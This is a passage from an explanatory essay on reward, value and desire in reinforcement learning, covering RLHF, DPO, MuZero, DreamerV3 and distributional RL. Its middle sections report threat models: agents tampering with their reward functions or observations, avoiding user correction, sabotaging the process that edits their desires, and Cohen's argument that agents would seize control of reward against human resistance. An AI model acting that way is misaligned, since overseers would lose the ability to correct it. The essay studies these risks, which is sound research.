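The trouble comes from a mismatch between how people choose and how the predictor assumes they choose, so one remedy is to change how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used the delivery game to try to get some people to choose by reward within the clip and others by regret. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the common name for methods of this kind.

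Displaying the relevant number beside each clip shifted both groups' choices in the intended direction, even though nobody told participants to use it. Teaching people to calculate the number themselves did too. But when the researchers taught people in one game and tested them in another, only the lessons about reward had an effect. They suspect regret was too tiring to work out in an unfamiliar game. Changing only the wording of the question helped in some settings but not others.

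When the researchers taught people to count only the reward in a clip, which in principle would keep their judgments about means out of the data, the learned reward functions led to comparatively poor driving. Teaching people to judge by regret improved the reward functions. The researchers had also given participants a list of what each event was worth. Most raters, such as people comparing two chatbot answers, have no such list. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite evidence that people sometimes override their own judgment when they know their choices will train a system, to teach it the norms they think it should have.

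### One response at a time

Companies have used the same kind of comparison to train language models. A rater sees two responses to a prompt and picks one, a predictor learns from these choices to score responses, and reinforcement learning trains the model to write responses that score well. The usual method treats each response as a complete task, even in the middle of a conversation, which amounts to setting the discount γ to 0.

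Confusing value with reward does much less harm when γ is 0. In the corridor, an agent that maximizes only the predicted reward on its next step chooses the door (0.9) over the start (0.81), then the food (1) over going back (0.81), so it gets the food. It loops only when it adds up predicted rewards over time.

Knox and colleagues use this to explain why the method has worked so well. On the usual interpretation, setting γ to 0 is arbitrary, and odd for conversations. If raters choose by regret, the predictor has learned advantages, and the response with the highest advantage is the best one whatever γ is. They conclude that the "reward function" here isn't a reward function in the ordinary sense. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also note that single-response comparisons hide most of the difference between the models of choice, and they expect the difference to matter more when language models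 learn over longer tasks.

Engineers sometimes deliberately build value into the reward. For models that reason in steps, *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) bases a step's value on the probability that the solution will end in the correct answer. If each step's reward were that probability, the rewards for ten steps with a 90% chance of success would total 9, while those for three would total 2.7, so the model could increase its reward by adding unnecessary steps. The paper instead relies on the result that advantages can replace rewards when each step's outcome is deterministic.

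### Rewards without a predictor

A language model can also learn from comparisons without a separate predictor. In direct preference optimization, the formula for choices stays the same, but the total reward for a response y to a prompt x becomes

λ log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the model before this training, and λ controls how strongly training keeps the two close. A response has a high implicit reward if training has made it more likely. Researchers can therefore use the finished model to calculate a reward for any response.

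It is tempting to go further and calculate a reward for each token, the word or piece of a word that the model adds at each step. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Each reward function for this process has exactly one optimal Q-function, and the reward can be recovered from it as

r(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s′)

The finished model doesn't determine Q*, however. As in Cao and colleagues' formula for recovering reward from behavior, the reward is

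r(s, a) = λ log [ π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ] + V(s) − V(s′)

and V can be any function of the text so far, with a value of 0 once the response is finished. The last two terms are a shaping reward with −V as the potential and no discount. They cancel over a whole response except for the value of the prompt, which is the same for both responses in a comparison.

For example, suppose the first term is 0.3 for the first token of a two-token response and 0.7 for the second. If V is 0 for the prompt, all of these are possible:

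| V after the first token | Reward for the first token | Reward for the second token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| −0.7 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, the opening is only a means to the ending, while in the last it is the only part with any reward. The same model fits both descriptions, so we can't tell from its probabilities which part of a response the raters valued for its own sake.

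Even the reward for a whole response can be misleading. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyzes how a training step on one response changes the implicit reward of another. The change depends partly on a factor for each pair of tokens, one from each response. This factor reflects whether the tokens match and what probabilities the model gave to the alternatives. Suppose that, at the same point in a restaurant review, a model gives "good" and "great" a probability of 0.5 each. The factor is 0.5 if both responses use "good" there, but −0.5 if one uses "good" and the other "great". Training the model to favor a review with "good" therefore tends to lower the implicit reward for "great", because raising the probability of one word lowers that of the other. A separate reward predictor could raise both scores. A low implicit reward for "great" is thus weak evidence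 that the raters disliked it.

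## Planning agents that predict their own reward

A reward predictor fitted to human choices is outside the agent and supplies its reward. Some planning agents also have an internal reward predictor, which they train on the rewards they have received and use to score the futures they simulate. They plan the way the model-based agent in the corridor does, which is close to how a person reasons from an end to the means.

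### Searching before each move

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero, a program that learned three board games and 57 Atari video games without being given their rules. Its representation network turns recent observations into an internal state. Its dynamics network takes an internal state and a possible action, and outputs the next internal state and a predicted reward. Its prediction network takes an internal state and outputs a value for that state and a probability for each action.

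Before it acts, MuZero runs a series of simulations, 800 per move in the board games and 50 in Atari. Each simulation follows a path of imagined actions, favoring those that have scored well so far and likely moves that the search has rarely tried. When the path reaches an untried action, the dynamics network supplies the reward and the new state, and the prediction network supplies that state's value, v. For a path of l steps, the score is

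G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(l−1) r_l + γ^l v

MuZero averages these scores for each action. Later simulations return more often to promising actions, and MuZero picks its move according to how often the search visited each action. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) explains that the search also produces training targets. The prediction network learns to match the search's choices, so later searches begin with better predictions.

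The predicted rewards cover the path and v covers everything after it, so each score mixes reward with cached value, as in Okitsu and Sakai's model of rats. *OptionZero* (2025), a descendant of MuZero that also plans with learned sequences of actions, builds on the same formula. In Go, v is nearly the whole score because board games give no reward before the end. A search from the opening adds up zeros and then adds the network's forecast of who will win.

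### Practicing in imagination

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, used a reward predictor differently. Their agent, DreamerV3, learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings and was the first to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples or a staged curriculum. Its world model learns to predict the next internal state, the reward and whether the run continues, and to reconstruct what the agent saw. An actor then practices inside this model, starting from remembered situations and imagining 16 steps ahead, while a critic learns to predict the return. The target for each imagined step is

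R = r + γc[ (1 − λ)v′ + λR′ ]

Here r is the predicted reward, c is 1 if the model predicts that the run continues and 0 otherwise, v′ is the critic's value for the next state, R′ is the next step's target, and λ sets how much weight R′ gets. At the end of the imagined run, the target is the critic's value. The actor then learns from these targets in the usual actor–critic way.

None of this happens when the agent acts in its actual environment. *Maximum Entropy Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that in an earlier version of Dreamer, the world model then only encodes the observation and passes it to the actor, which picks an action. Murphy classes this design as "background planning". *DiffDreamer* (2026), a paper on flying small drones, says that imagined futures can give a policy a richer learning signal than model-free training does. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) removes the part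 that reconstructs images but still trains the actor only on imagined runs.

### Changing the predicted reward

The table compares an edit that changes only the predicted reward for eating, setting it to 0, with one that sets every stored value to 0. The searches are simpler than MuZero's because they follow the best path instead of averaging and don't use move probabilities.

| Agent | Predicted reward for food set to 0 | Stored values set to 0 |
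|---|---|---|
| Search one step deep | Goes to the door, then turns back | Indifferent at the start, eats at the door |
| Search many steps deep | Finds almost nothing worth doing | Goes to the food |
| Actor after training | Goes to the food | Goes to the food |

The shallow search behaves like the one-step version of Okitsu and Sakai's model after the food spoiled. The stored values of the start and the door haven't changed, so the search predicts the loss only once the agent is at the door. A deep search discounts those old values until they hardly matter, but this depends on γ. MuZero used a discount of 0.997 in Atari, so the old value at the end of a 50-step path, the longest that 50 simulations could build, would still keep 86% of its weight.

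MuZero's move probabilities would also limit the edit's effect. In Atari, MuZero played well with a single simulation, which amounts to choosing by those probabilities alone. Search mattered more in Go, where MuZero kept improving with searches up to about a hundred times as long as those in training.

DreamerV3 would respond to the edit only if it kept training. Take λ to be 0.5, and suppose the actor imagines walking to the food. The target for eating is now 0, and the target for stepping to the door is 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.45, down from 0.9. As the critic learns that the door is worth nothing, that target also falls to 0, and training no longer reinforces going forward, even though the agent hasn't taken a real step. But ordinary training would also undo the edit, because the predictor would keep learning from remembered runs in which eating brought a reward of 1. The critic learns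 from those remembered rewards too.

If a final desire must play a part in the choices it explains, MuZero's reward predictor is a reasonable candidate, at least for outcomes the search can reach. DreamerV3's reward predictor is a poor candidate once training ends, because it plays no part in choosing the next action. It explains how the actor got its tendencies, as food pellets explain how an overtrained rat came to press a lever.

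The actor may still contain a model of its surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents need world models*, proved that any agent able to generalize to multi-step goals must have learned one, and that the model can be extracted from the agent's policy. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the proof to agents that choose partly at random and can't observe everything. An actor trained on a single task need not meet the conditions of these proofs, though. The proofs also concern knowledge of how the environment behaves, so they give no reason to think that the actor consults predicted reward.

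Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, draws a similar distinction between agents. He argues that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency, and that those that search forward through a model can do what can reasonably be called acting for reasons. This view is appealing in the corridor example, where a deep search prefers the door because, in its model, the door leads to food and food brings reward. If either link fails, the search's preference disappears, while the trained actor's would survive.

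MuZero fits Butlin's description less neatly. Its model learns to predict rewards, values and moves, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that it doesn't have to reconstruct observations perfectly. If a shelf and a closet had always been worth the same, the model could treat them as one place. What MuZero represents about the world therefore depends on its rewards, which makes it hard to separate its beliefs from its desires. In the opening of a Go game, it chooses moves mostly because they lead to positions with a high cached value.

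### What the predictor is about

*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) explains that MuZero's reward predictor learns from the reward the program received. In the corridor, that reward was 1 whenever the agent ate, and also whenever the channel that carries reward into the agent read 1. The two always occurred together, so one can't tell from the training data whether the predictor represents eating or the channel's reading.

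Counting readings and counting meals give different returns if someone installs a lever at the start that makes the channel read 1 forever. Pulling the lever returns 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 if readings count, but 0 if meals count. Walking to the food returns 0.9 in both cases.

When MuZero plays chess, its reward predictor is about the game, if it is about anything. The program sees only boards, and its internal state needs to hold only what helps it predict rewards, values and moves, so it has had no reason to represent the computer that records its wins. Whether a predictor is about the task or the machinery that records reward matters for agents that can observe that machinery and affect it.

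Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied idealized agents of this kind. They imagined a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's senses that lets the agent rewrite whatever it observes. An agent that maximizes reward will set its observed reward to the maximum of 1 once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth more than P per step, and not using it is worth less than Pr̄ + (1 − P), so the agent uses the box by the time

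P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If the agent expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it uses the box once it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.

Removing reward doesn't solve the problem. Ring and Orseau also consider an agent whose goal is to make a certain sequence of observations occur, and it uses the box to produce that sequence. An agent that wants to predict its observations uses the box to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because observations it wrote itself teach it nothing about the world outside. The other three, including the reward maximizer, go wrong because their ends concern what they observe. The box need not make these agents passive. Ring and Orseau argue that if the environment can alter the agent's code, a reward maximizer with a box can behave just like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

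Bill Hibbard's remedy is to calculate utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its observations. Such an agent would predict that after pulling the lever it would still be at the start with nothing to eat, and would score that future at 0. This requires an accurate model, but *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that agents with inaccurate models will fail in simpler and more serious ways anyway. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

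### Today's reward function or tomorrow's

An agent could also change the reward function itself. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, show that its incentive to do so depends on which function it uses to judge the future. Let R(s; θ) be the reward for state s when the function has settings θ, and let k be the present step. The agent can maximize either of these sums over future steps t:

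Future functions: Σ R(s_t; θ_t)

Current function: Σ R(s_t; θ_k)

An agent that evaluates future outcomes with the function it will have then can raise its score by making that function more generous. This doesn't help an agent that uses its current function, because it judges the altered future by that function too. People usually judge the future by their current final ends. A father who wants his child to do well wouldn't count it as a success if he stopped caring and became easier to satisfy.

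Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function at first mistakenly rewards rocks. Walking past the user corrects the function, and stepping on certain tiles changes what it rewards.

| How the agent judges the future | What it does |
|---|---|
| By future functions | Makes rocks and diamonds both rewarding, then collects both |
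| By its current function, expecting later functions to guide its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By its current function, ignoring that later functions will guide its later actions | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |
| By the user's intended function, which it tries to learn | Visits the user to find out, then collects diamonds |

An agent that cares only about its present ends may protect them from correction. The good results also depend on assumptions, including that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's choices. If others can read the function, the agent may have reason to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

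MuZero scores simulated futures with its current reward predictor, which resembles using the current reward function. But the predictor estimates observed reward, so if MuZero had pulled the corridor's lever during training, the predictor would have learned to score lever-pulling highly, and planning with it would favor the lever.

The last row of the table resembles a proposal that Daniel Dewey made in 2011. Dewey's "value learners" are uncertain which utility function is the right one. They score a possible history h by averaging over the candidates, U:

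Score(h) = Σ P(U | h) U(h)

Suppose an agent at the start of the corridor gives probability p to the hypothesis that readings are what matter, and the rest to the hypothesis that meals are. The lever is worth 10p and the food is worth 0.9, so the agent pulls the lever if p is above 0.09. Like de Font-Reaulx's evidentialist agents, it can dismiss a false reward signal only if it already doubts that the signal is what matters. Everitt and colleagues make the related point that agents that learn the intended reward function never observe the intended reward, so the designer has to specify how the data bear on it, and a mistake in that specification can lead the agent to ignore a correct update.

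### Testing where reward comes from

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent that learns its goal from reward can never tell whether the goal is the reward signal or what the signal represents. If people send a large reward when something about the world satisfies them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

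Dewey's value learner cannot test its two hypotheses by pulling the lever, because both predict a reading of 1 and differ only on whether that reading matters. An agent that is simply trying to predict its reward can test its hypotheses this way, because the lever will bring 0 if reward follows eating and 1 if reward follows the channel. The agent pulls the lever and gets 1, because its reward is whatever the channel reads. It also risks little by trying. If the lever does nothing, the agent loses one step and its return falls from 0.9 to 0.81. If the lever works, the return is 10. Pulling the lever is therefore worthwhile once the agent gives the channel hypothesis a probability of about 1%.

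In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen restates the argument's six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and probably acts rationally on them.
3. It has no strong initial bias against the hypothesis that its goal concerns the physical reward signal.
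4. Experiments that could separate the hypotheses cost little.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win.

The last two extend the argument to say that an agent that seeks control over its reward would get it despite human resistance, and Cohen expects that people would not survive this.

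Cohen concedes that the third assumption probably fails for an agent that has only seen and played chess. "The world is a chessboard" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that includes a computer, a simulated game and a memory cell recording who won. He expects the assumption to hold for agents that do economically useful work, because most of them will have to model the real world.

Critics object that capable agents need not be trying to get reward, which is close to Turner's view. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to form hypotheses about what produces reward, test them and act on the best one, and Cohen calls this deliberately optimizing reward. The example shows that such an agent must use reward as information about what counts as success, but not that it would accept reward from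 any source. Someone who learns the aim of a game from its score may have no interest in editing the score, and they would play the same way as a score maximizer until they had a chance to cheat. Cohen's argument is much stronger for an agent whose planner selects whatever future has the highest predicted reward reading and whose predictor keeps learning.

Cohen also doubts that judging the future by the current reward function would help. An agent that judges outcomes by a fixed function of its observations could still arrange to observe whatever scores highest. Everitt and colleagues propose a separate remedy for this problem, but Cohen argues that it requires designers to supply a perfect model of the world, which they can't do.

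### Desires and the process that edits them

Steven Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, describes a planner with learned reward and value estimates as an agent that acts on its desires and a "little demon" that sees the reward signal and edits those desires to match it. If the agent rates an outcome's desirability at 10 and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon lowers the desirability of whatever the agent had in mind. The demon doesn't understand the world or the agent's desires, so it relies on simple rules.

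On Byrnes's account, the agent's desires include both the reward predictor and the value function, and it needs both to make sense of an imagined future. In the corridor, value drops from 1 at the door to 0 at the food. Without a reward predictor, the agent couldn't tell whether the drop was an error in its values or the result of a reward it expected to collect on that step. The account therefore distinguishes reward from value but places the true reward function outside the agent, so the agent generally tries to get what it has come to desire rather than to maximize the reward signal.

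Byrnes adds another layer to explain why the rats suddenly wanted salt. Experience trains a set of predictions, such as "this plan leads to eating salt", and older parts of the brain then determine how desirable each predicted result is, given the body's current state. Desires can therefore change without new experience of the outcome. People don't welcome every such change. Byrnes wouldn't mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind a lot if his brain made him stop loving his children. He expects an artificial agent that knows about the demon to try to sabotage it by default, for the same reason that one of Everitt and colleagues' agents avoids the user.

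Such an agent could come to desire the reward signal itself, but Byrnes expects this to be one desire among many, partly because of a principle he calls "finders keepers". Once a desire predicts a reward accurately, the demon has no error left to correct. For example, a child learns that candy is rewarding, and later learns that certain brain signals accompany the candy. This discovery doesn't make the child want the signals, because candy already predicts the reward.

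The rule for learning reward weights from successor features behaves the same way. Suppose the corridor agent has one feature for eating and another for a high reading. If it notices only the food at first, the food's weight rises to 1, and the reading's weight stays at 0 even after the agent notices the reading. If it notices both from the start and the step size is 0.5, one meal raises each weight to 0.5. Together the weights predict the reward exactly, so learning stops and the agent keeps a partial desire for the reading.

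This protection lasts only while food and high readings occur together. Suppose the agent that wants only food accidentally touches a lever that makes the channel read 1 for one step. It expected 0, so the reading's weight rises to 0.5. At the next meal it expects 1.5 and gets 1, so the weights fall to 0.75 for food and 0.25 for the reading. If it keeps touching the lever between meals, the reading's weight approaches 1 and food's weight approaches 0.

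## Agents that learn whole distributions of return

Every value estimate so far has been an average. When the last step in the corridor succeeded only half the time, the door's value fell to 0.5, the same value as a door that always leads to half as much food. An agent that stores only averages cannot prefer the safer door. People often prefer the safer option in such cases, and philosophers disagree about whether this caution is part of their final ends.

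### Storing the possible returns

Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, had agents learn how probable each possible return is. They write Z(s, a) for the random return that follows an action. Its average is the familiar Q(s, a). The Bellman equation for a policy becomes

Z(s, a) = R(s, a) + γZ(s′, a′)

where the equals sign means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. At the door with the unreliable last step, the return is 1 or 0 with equal probability. At the start, it is 0.9 or 0. The spread comes from chance in the environment. It is a different thing from the uncertainty in Daw and colleagues' model of habits, which was about how good the agent's own estimates were.

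The program C51 has 51 evenly spaced return levels from −10 to 10, and it learns a probability for each. After a step, it takes the distribution for the next state, multiplies every level by γ and adds the reward. The results usually fall between levels, so the program splits each probability between the two nearest ones. With levels at 0, 0.5 and 1, a return of 0.9 would count as 80% at 1 and 20% at 0.5, which keeps the average at 0.9.

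Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, fixed the probabilities and let the levels move. Each of N levels stands for an equal share of the probability, and level i follows the rule

θ_i ← θ_i + α(τ_i − B), with τ_i = (2i − 1) / 2N

Here B is 1 if the latest sampled return, r + γz′, falls below the level, and 0 otherwise. With two levels, τ is 0.25 for the lower and 0.75 for the upper. The lower level drops by 0.75α after a return below it and rises by 0.25α after any other return, so it settles near the bottom of the range. At the unreliable door, the two levels settle near 0 and 1.

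Both programs still choose the action with the highest average return, so their preferences stay the same. Averaging both sides of the equation for Z gives the ordinary equation for Q. Bellemare and colleagues prove that the averages converge on Q*, although the distributions may not converge. If a safe return of 0 ties with a gamble on 1 or −1, the agent can switch between them forever, and the distribution for the previous state keeps switching too. This doesn't harm an agent that compares only averages, because the average stays the same. A crude approximation of the distribution can do more harm by distorting the average. Two quantile levels would give a 30% chance of 1 an average of 0.5 instead of 0.3, but with the 200 levels that Dabney and colleagues used, the error is at most 0.0025.

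The agents nevertheless played much better. Across 57 Atari games, the median score was 79% of human level for a standard agent that learned averages, 178% for C51 and 211% for the best quantile agent. Bellemare and colleagues think the benefit arises because neural networks only approximate values. In Space Invaders, for instance, C51 kept the returns from losing and from surviving separate, whereas an average would have blended them into a return that never occurs. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) noted that theoretical explanations were scarce and that most of the evidence came from agents with deep networks. Whatever the explanation, the agent learns more about the consequences of its actions, but its goal does not change.

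### Three ways to make an agent cautious

Suppose an agent can choose between a certain return of 40 and an even chance of 100 or 0. The gamble has the higher average, 50. An engineer who wants the agent to take the 40 has several options.

The engineer can transform each return before averaging. If the agent averages square roots, each additional unit of return counts for less than the one before. A certain return of 40 then scores √40 ≈ 6.32, while an even chance of 100 or 0 scores 0.5 × √100 = 5.

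The engineer can also keep the returns the same and change the read-out, the rule that turns a stored distribution into a single score. An agent that averages only the worst half of the possible returns scores the sure prize at 40 and the gamble at 0. Financial analysts call this measure "conditional value at risk".

Or the engineer can make the agent learn faster from bad surprises than from good ones, which requires no stored distribution:

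V ← V + α⁺δ if δ > 0, and V ← V + α⁻δ otherwise

Here δ is the temporal-difference error. If α⁻ is twice α⁺, the estimate for the gamble stops drifting when 100 − V = 2V, or V = 33.3. That is less than 40, so this agent also takes the sure prize.

The three agents agree here but not in general. The table's second pair of options halves the chance of each prize and gives 0 the rest of the time. The third pair also halves the chances but gives 100 the rest of the time. Each cell lists the score of the option with the 40 prize, then that of the other option.

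| Scoring rule | 40, or a 50% chance of 100 | 50% chance of 40, or 25% chance of 100 | 40 or 100 at even odds, or 75% chance of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 40, 50 | 20, 25 | 70, 75 |
| Average square root | 6.32, 5 | 3.16, 2.5 | 8.16, 7.5 |
| Average of the worst half | 40, 0 | 0, 0 | 40, 50 |
| Bad surprises count double | 40, 33.3 | 13.3, 14.3 | 60, 60 |

The square-root agent always prefers the option with the 40 prize. The worst-half agent becomes indifferent when the alternative is 0, because the worst half of both options is then nothing. It prefers the gamble when the alternative is 100. The agent that learns faster from bad surprises switches to the long shot in the second pair. In the 1950s, the economist Maurice Allais drew attention to similar switches in people's choices.

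The agents also differ in how easily they could become bolder. An agent with stored distributions can choose differently as soon as its read-out changes, much as the agent with successor features could after its weights changed. It has the same weakness, since its distributions describe returns under its old policy. The agent with unequal step sizes stored only 33.3 for the gamble, so it would have to gamble again under new step sizes to learn a new value.

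### Which kinds of caution a reward function can express

If caution is part of an agent's final ends and reward fixes those ends, some reward function ought to produce the same choices in an agent that maximizes the average. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives exact conditions for this. It starts from preferences between gambles over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and states five axioms:

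1. Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
3. Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them the agent prefers.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
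5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1.

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and they guarantee a utility function u whose average ranks every gamble. All five hold exactly when a reward and a discount for each step satisfy

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

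The worst-half agent violates independence, because the table's second and third pairs are the original options mixed with 0 and with 100. The agent with unequal step sizes also violates independence. No reward function, even one that depends on the whole history, would give an average-maximizer either agent's full set of preferences.

The square-root agent satisfies the first four axioms but not the fifth. Suppose it collects 100 and then faces the original choice. Taking the 40 would then score √140 = 11.83, while gambling would score 12.07 on average, so the agent gambles instead of taking the 40. A discount between 0 and 1 can shrink or erase a preference but can't reverse it. An agent that sees only the current options also can't tell whether it should take the 40 or gamble.

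The remedy is to give the agent a running total. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) studies agents whose state includes such a total, known as the "stock", and shows how to turn their objectives into ordinary reinforcement learning by designing a suitable reward. For the square-root agent without discounting, this reward works:

r′ = √(stock + r) − √stock

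Over a run, the intermediate terms cancel, as they did in potential-based shaping, and leave the square root of the final total minus the square root of the initial stock. An agent that maximizes the average of r′ takes the 40 when it has nothing and gambles when it has 100. Its caution now comes entirely from the reward. The paper also introduces DηN, a deep learning agent that combines the quantile method with a stock, and shows that distributional methods can optimize some objectives that classic methods can't, even when both have access to the stock. Abel and Ho mention that this approach makes it easier to express the goal of keeping a total within a given range.

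Some cautious agents don't need a stock. Let an agent's utility for a total G be 1 − e^(−kG), which also rises more slowly as G grows. A reward of x followed by further returns of G then has a utility of

(1 − e^(−kx)) + e^(−kx) × (1 − e^(−kG))

This already has the form the theorem requires, with a reward of 1 − e^(−kx) and a discount of e^(−kx). With k at 0.02, the sure prize scores 0.55 and the gamble 0.43, and collecting 100 first shrinks that gap without reversing it. Part of this agent's caution is in the discount, so its rewards alone don't show all of it. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) makes the general point that reward alone is enough only if preferences satisfy a further condition, additivity. Otherwise, the agent may also need a multiplier for each step.

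Penalizing variance can make an agent turn down free reward. In an example from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, an agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses an action that brings 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the agent scores policies by the average minus three times the variance, the first policy scores 0.75 and the second scores 1. The agent therefore chooses 0 after receiving 1, and it has to remember its first reward to follow this policy. Few people would call this caution, since the agent is avoiding a good outcome.

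### Is caution a desire?

On the orthodox view in decision theory, caution reflects how much a person values each outcome. Someone who takes the 40 does so because 100 is less than twice as good as 40. This view fits the curved transform. It also fits the reward–desire mapping, because the transform can become part of the reward. Probabilities then represent what the agent believes, rewards represent what it finally wants, and nothing else is needed to explain its choices.

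Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that this runs together two kinds of people. One gets less out of each additional unit. The other values every unit equally but cares especially about how badly things could turn out. For Buchak, the second person's caution is neither a belief nor a desire for any outcome. It is a third element, which settles how much the better and worse possibilities count when the person pursues an end. If a gamble gives the better of two outcomes with probability p, its worth is

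u(worse) + w(p) × [ u(better) − u(worse) ]

The function w describes the person's attitude to risk. If w(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary average. If w(p) = p² and utility equals the size of the prize, the even chance of 100 is worth 25, so the person takes the 40. The worst-half average is an extreme case, in which w(p) is 0 for any chance p up to one half and 2p − 1 above that.

So Buchak's third element fits naturally in the read-out. Two agents with the same rewards and the same stored distributions could choose differently, one taking the 40 and the other gambling. On Buchak's view, they have the same final ends. The mapping could still be correct about those ends, but reward and value would not be enough to explain what the agents do.

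Orthodox theorists object that such agents can't keep to their own plans. Suppose someone tosses a coin. Heads brings 100 and ends the run, and tails brings the original choice between 40 and an even chance of 100 or 0. Before the toss, the worst-half agent is in the position shown in the table's third column. Planning to gamble after tails scores 50 and planning to take the 40 scores 40, so it plans to gamble. Once tails comes up, the 40 scores 40 and the gamble scores 0, so it takes the 40. Before the toss, it would even give up almost 10 from every outcome to have the option of taking the 40 removed. The square-root agent has no such conflict as long as it keeps track of its stock.

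A defender of Buchak can reply that people should judge a plan as a whole and then stick to it. The mathematics shows what sticking to it would take. The worst-half average equals the highest value, over all possible targets b, of

b − 2 × (average shortfall below b)

Before the toss, the best target for the gambling plan is 100, which gives 100 − 2 × 25 = 50. If the agent keeps that target after tails, taking the 40 leaves it 60 short, while gambling leaves it 50 short on average, so it carries out the plan. But it is then risking everything for a target that made sense only because the coin might have landed heads. The two sides disagree, roughly, about whether this is integrity or stubbornness. Buchak also argues that a person who will get only one of the possible outcomes has no special reason to choose by the average.

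The target also makes the two views hard to tell apart from behavior. If b is fixed, a penalty at the end for any shortfall is an ordinary reward, and maximizing its average leads to the same plan. An observer who saw the agent in only one environment could describe it as an orthodox agent with a target of 100. The difference would appear only when the options changed and the agent picked a new target.

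Unequal step sizes avoid the conflict between plans, because the agent bases its value for the coin toss on its stored value for the choice that follows. But its value for a gamble then depends on how many stages the gamble has. The agent values a 25% chance of 100 at 14.3 when it comes from a single draw, but at 11.1 when it requires winning two coin tosses. This looks more like pessimism that builds up at every stage than a view about what is worth having. The update rule doesn't determine whether the agent's value of 33.3 for the original gamble is a mistake. It is a false belief if it is supposed to be the gamble's average return, but not if it is supposed to be what the gamble is worth to the agent.

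Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley, in *How Valuable Are Chances?* (2015), use only belief and desire but let people have desires about chances themselves. A parent with one treat and two children may prefer tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child, because the parent wants both to have a chance. Similarly, a cautious person may want certainty. If certainty is worth an extra 15, the sure prize is worth 55 and the gamble 50. When both prizes are uncertain, neither gets the bonus, and the less likely prize is worth 25 while the other is worth 20.

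To build this into an agent, an engineer would need a reward function that takes the chances as an input and adds 15 whenever the agent secures a guaranteed prize. The bonus would arrive before the prize, so the agent would learn to seek certainty as it learns to seek food. Devaluation might then distinguish this agent from one with a cautious read-out, such as the worst-half agent. If every prize became worthless, the worst-half agent would be indifferent, while the agent with the bonus would still choose the guaranteed option. Stefánsson and Bradley could answer that people want certainty only about things that matter to them, so the bonus should disappear when the prizes lose their value. That would be more realistic, but devaluation would no longer distinguish the two agents.

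Critics can also object that a theory with desires about chances permits almost any pattern of choice. They can make a similar objection when defenders of the orthodox view say that getting 0 after turning down a sure 40 includes disappointment and is therefore worse than an ordinary 0. Both explanations account for a switch like the one Allais described by adding something to the outcomes. They are more convincing when the added desire also explains other behavior, as the parent's concern for fairness would.

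### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, looked in the brain for unequal responses to good and bad surprises. They reanalyzed recordings of dopamine neurons in mice that received one of seven amounts of water at random, from 0.1 to 20 microliters. If every neuron used the same average prediction, they should all switch from a dip in firing to a burst at the same amount of water. But when the mice received 5 microliters, 13 of 40 neurons fired significantly above their baseline and 10 fired significantly below it.

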